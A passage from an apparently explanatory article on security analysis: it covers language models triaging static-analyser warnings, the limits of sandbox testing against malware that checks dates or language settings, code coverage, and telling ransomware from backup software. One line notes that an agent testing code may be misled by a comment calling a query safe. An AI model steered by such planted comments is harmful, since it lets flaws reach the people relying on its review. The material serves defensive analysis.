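| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |

EVIDENT had the lowest overall accuracy of the four complete systems, at 71%, compared with 73% to 76.5% for the others. Accuracy gives equal weight to keeping a false alarm and dropping a real bug, which few security teams would accept.

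In the second row, the model had EVIDENT's harnesses and the analyser's results but still dismissed four real bugs. In three cases it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it overruled a correct alarm. Giving a model behavioural evidence therefore doesn't ensure that its verdict depends on that evidence.

The perfect score on real bugs calls for some caution because there were only 40 bugs, and a true loss rate of up to about 7% could still produce no losses in a sample that small. All but one of the bugs came from the same detector, and the researchers had debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The checks also don't prove that the harness keeps every behaviour of the original program.

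### Behaviour that a test doesn't trigger

A program's behavior can depend on the date, the machine's settings or a reply from the internet as well as on its input, so a clean run covers only the environment in which it took place. The DarkSide ransomware, for example, checked a computer's language and did not attack machines set to Russian. A sandbox with Russian settings would have recorded nothing harmful.

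Trying more environments helps, but the combinations multiply. Covering each day of a year takes 365 runs, and covering each day in 100 language settings takes 36,500. Symbolic execution can instead treat the date as unknown and use a solver to find which date triggers the harmful code. This fails if the condition depends on something outside the program, such as a password that only the attacker knows. If the program downloads the harmful code later, that code isn't there to analyse yet.

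Some environments are also hard to build. Shakevsky and colleagues mention software that needs special hardware or a login through another company, and say that imitating either one inaccurately can cause both missed flaws and false alarms.

Testers often measure coverage as the share of lines that their tests execute, but tests with 100% coverage can still miss a flaw. For example, a single run of version A with the input `ABC` executes every line of `find` without revealing the flaw.

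An agent that can run code may still run the wrong test. Such agents have followed false leads or used up their budgets on irrelevant text, and if a comment describes a query as safe, an agent may test something else instead.

If the verdict stays "unknown", the owner can still limit any damage by restricting what the program can do when it runs. A program without network access can't send files to a stranger, even if a particular date or language setting triggers the attempt.

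### The same effects for different purposes

A backup tool and ransomware may both read every file on a disk, write an encrypted copy and delete the original. Both would then violate the property "never encrypts the user's files". They differ in whether the owner agreed to this and can get the files back.

Running a program that encrypts files can help show whether it is ransomware or backup software. The tester can try to restore the files with the key the program gave the user, and watch whether the key leaves the machine. Neither test is conclusive, because badly written backup software may fail to restore anything, and a legitimate backup service may keep the key on its own servers.

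Language models also have difficulty judging the purpose of code. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to identify the malicious behaviours in 370 packages. The models recognised behaviours with a distinctive code pattern but missed those that depended on context or the author's intent. The researchers note that code that is harmless by itself can be malicious in combination with other code. For example, whether sending data to a server is malicious depends on what the data is and whether the user expects it to be sent.

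For some programs, no analysis of the code can show whether they are malicious. Attackers have locked victims' files with BitLocker, the same Windows disk encryption that companies use to protect their laptops. A scanner can detect that BitLocker encrypts the disk, but whether that is an attack depends on who started it and who holds the key.
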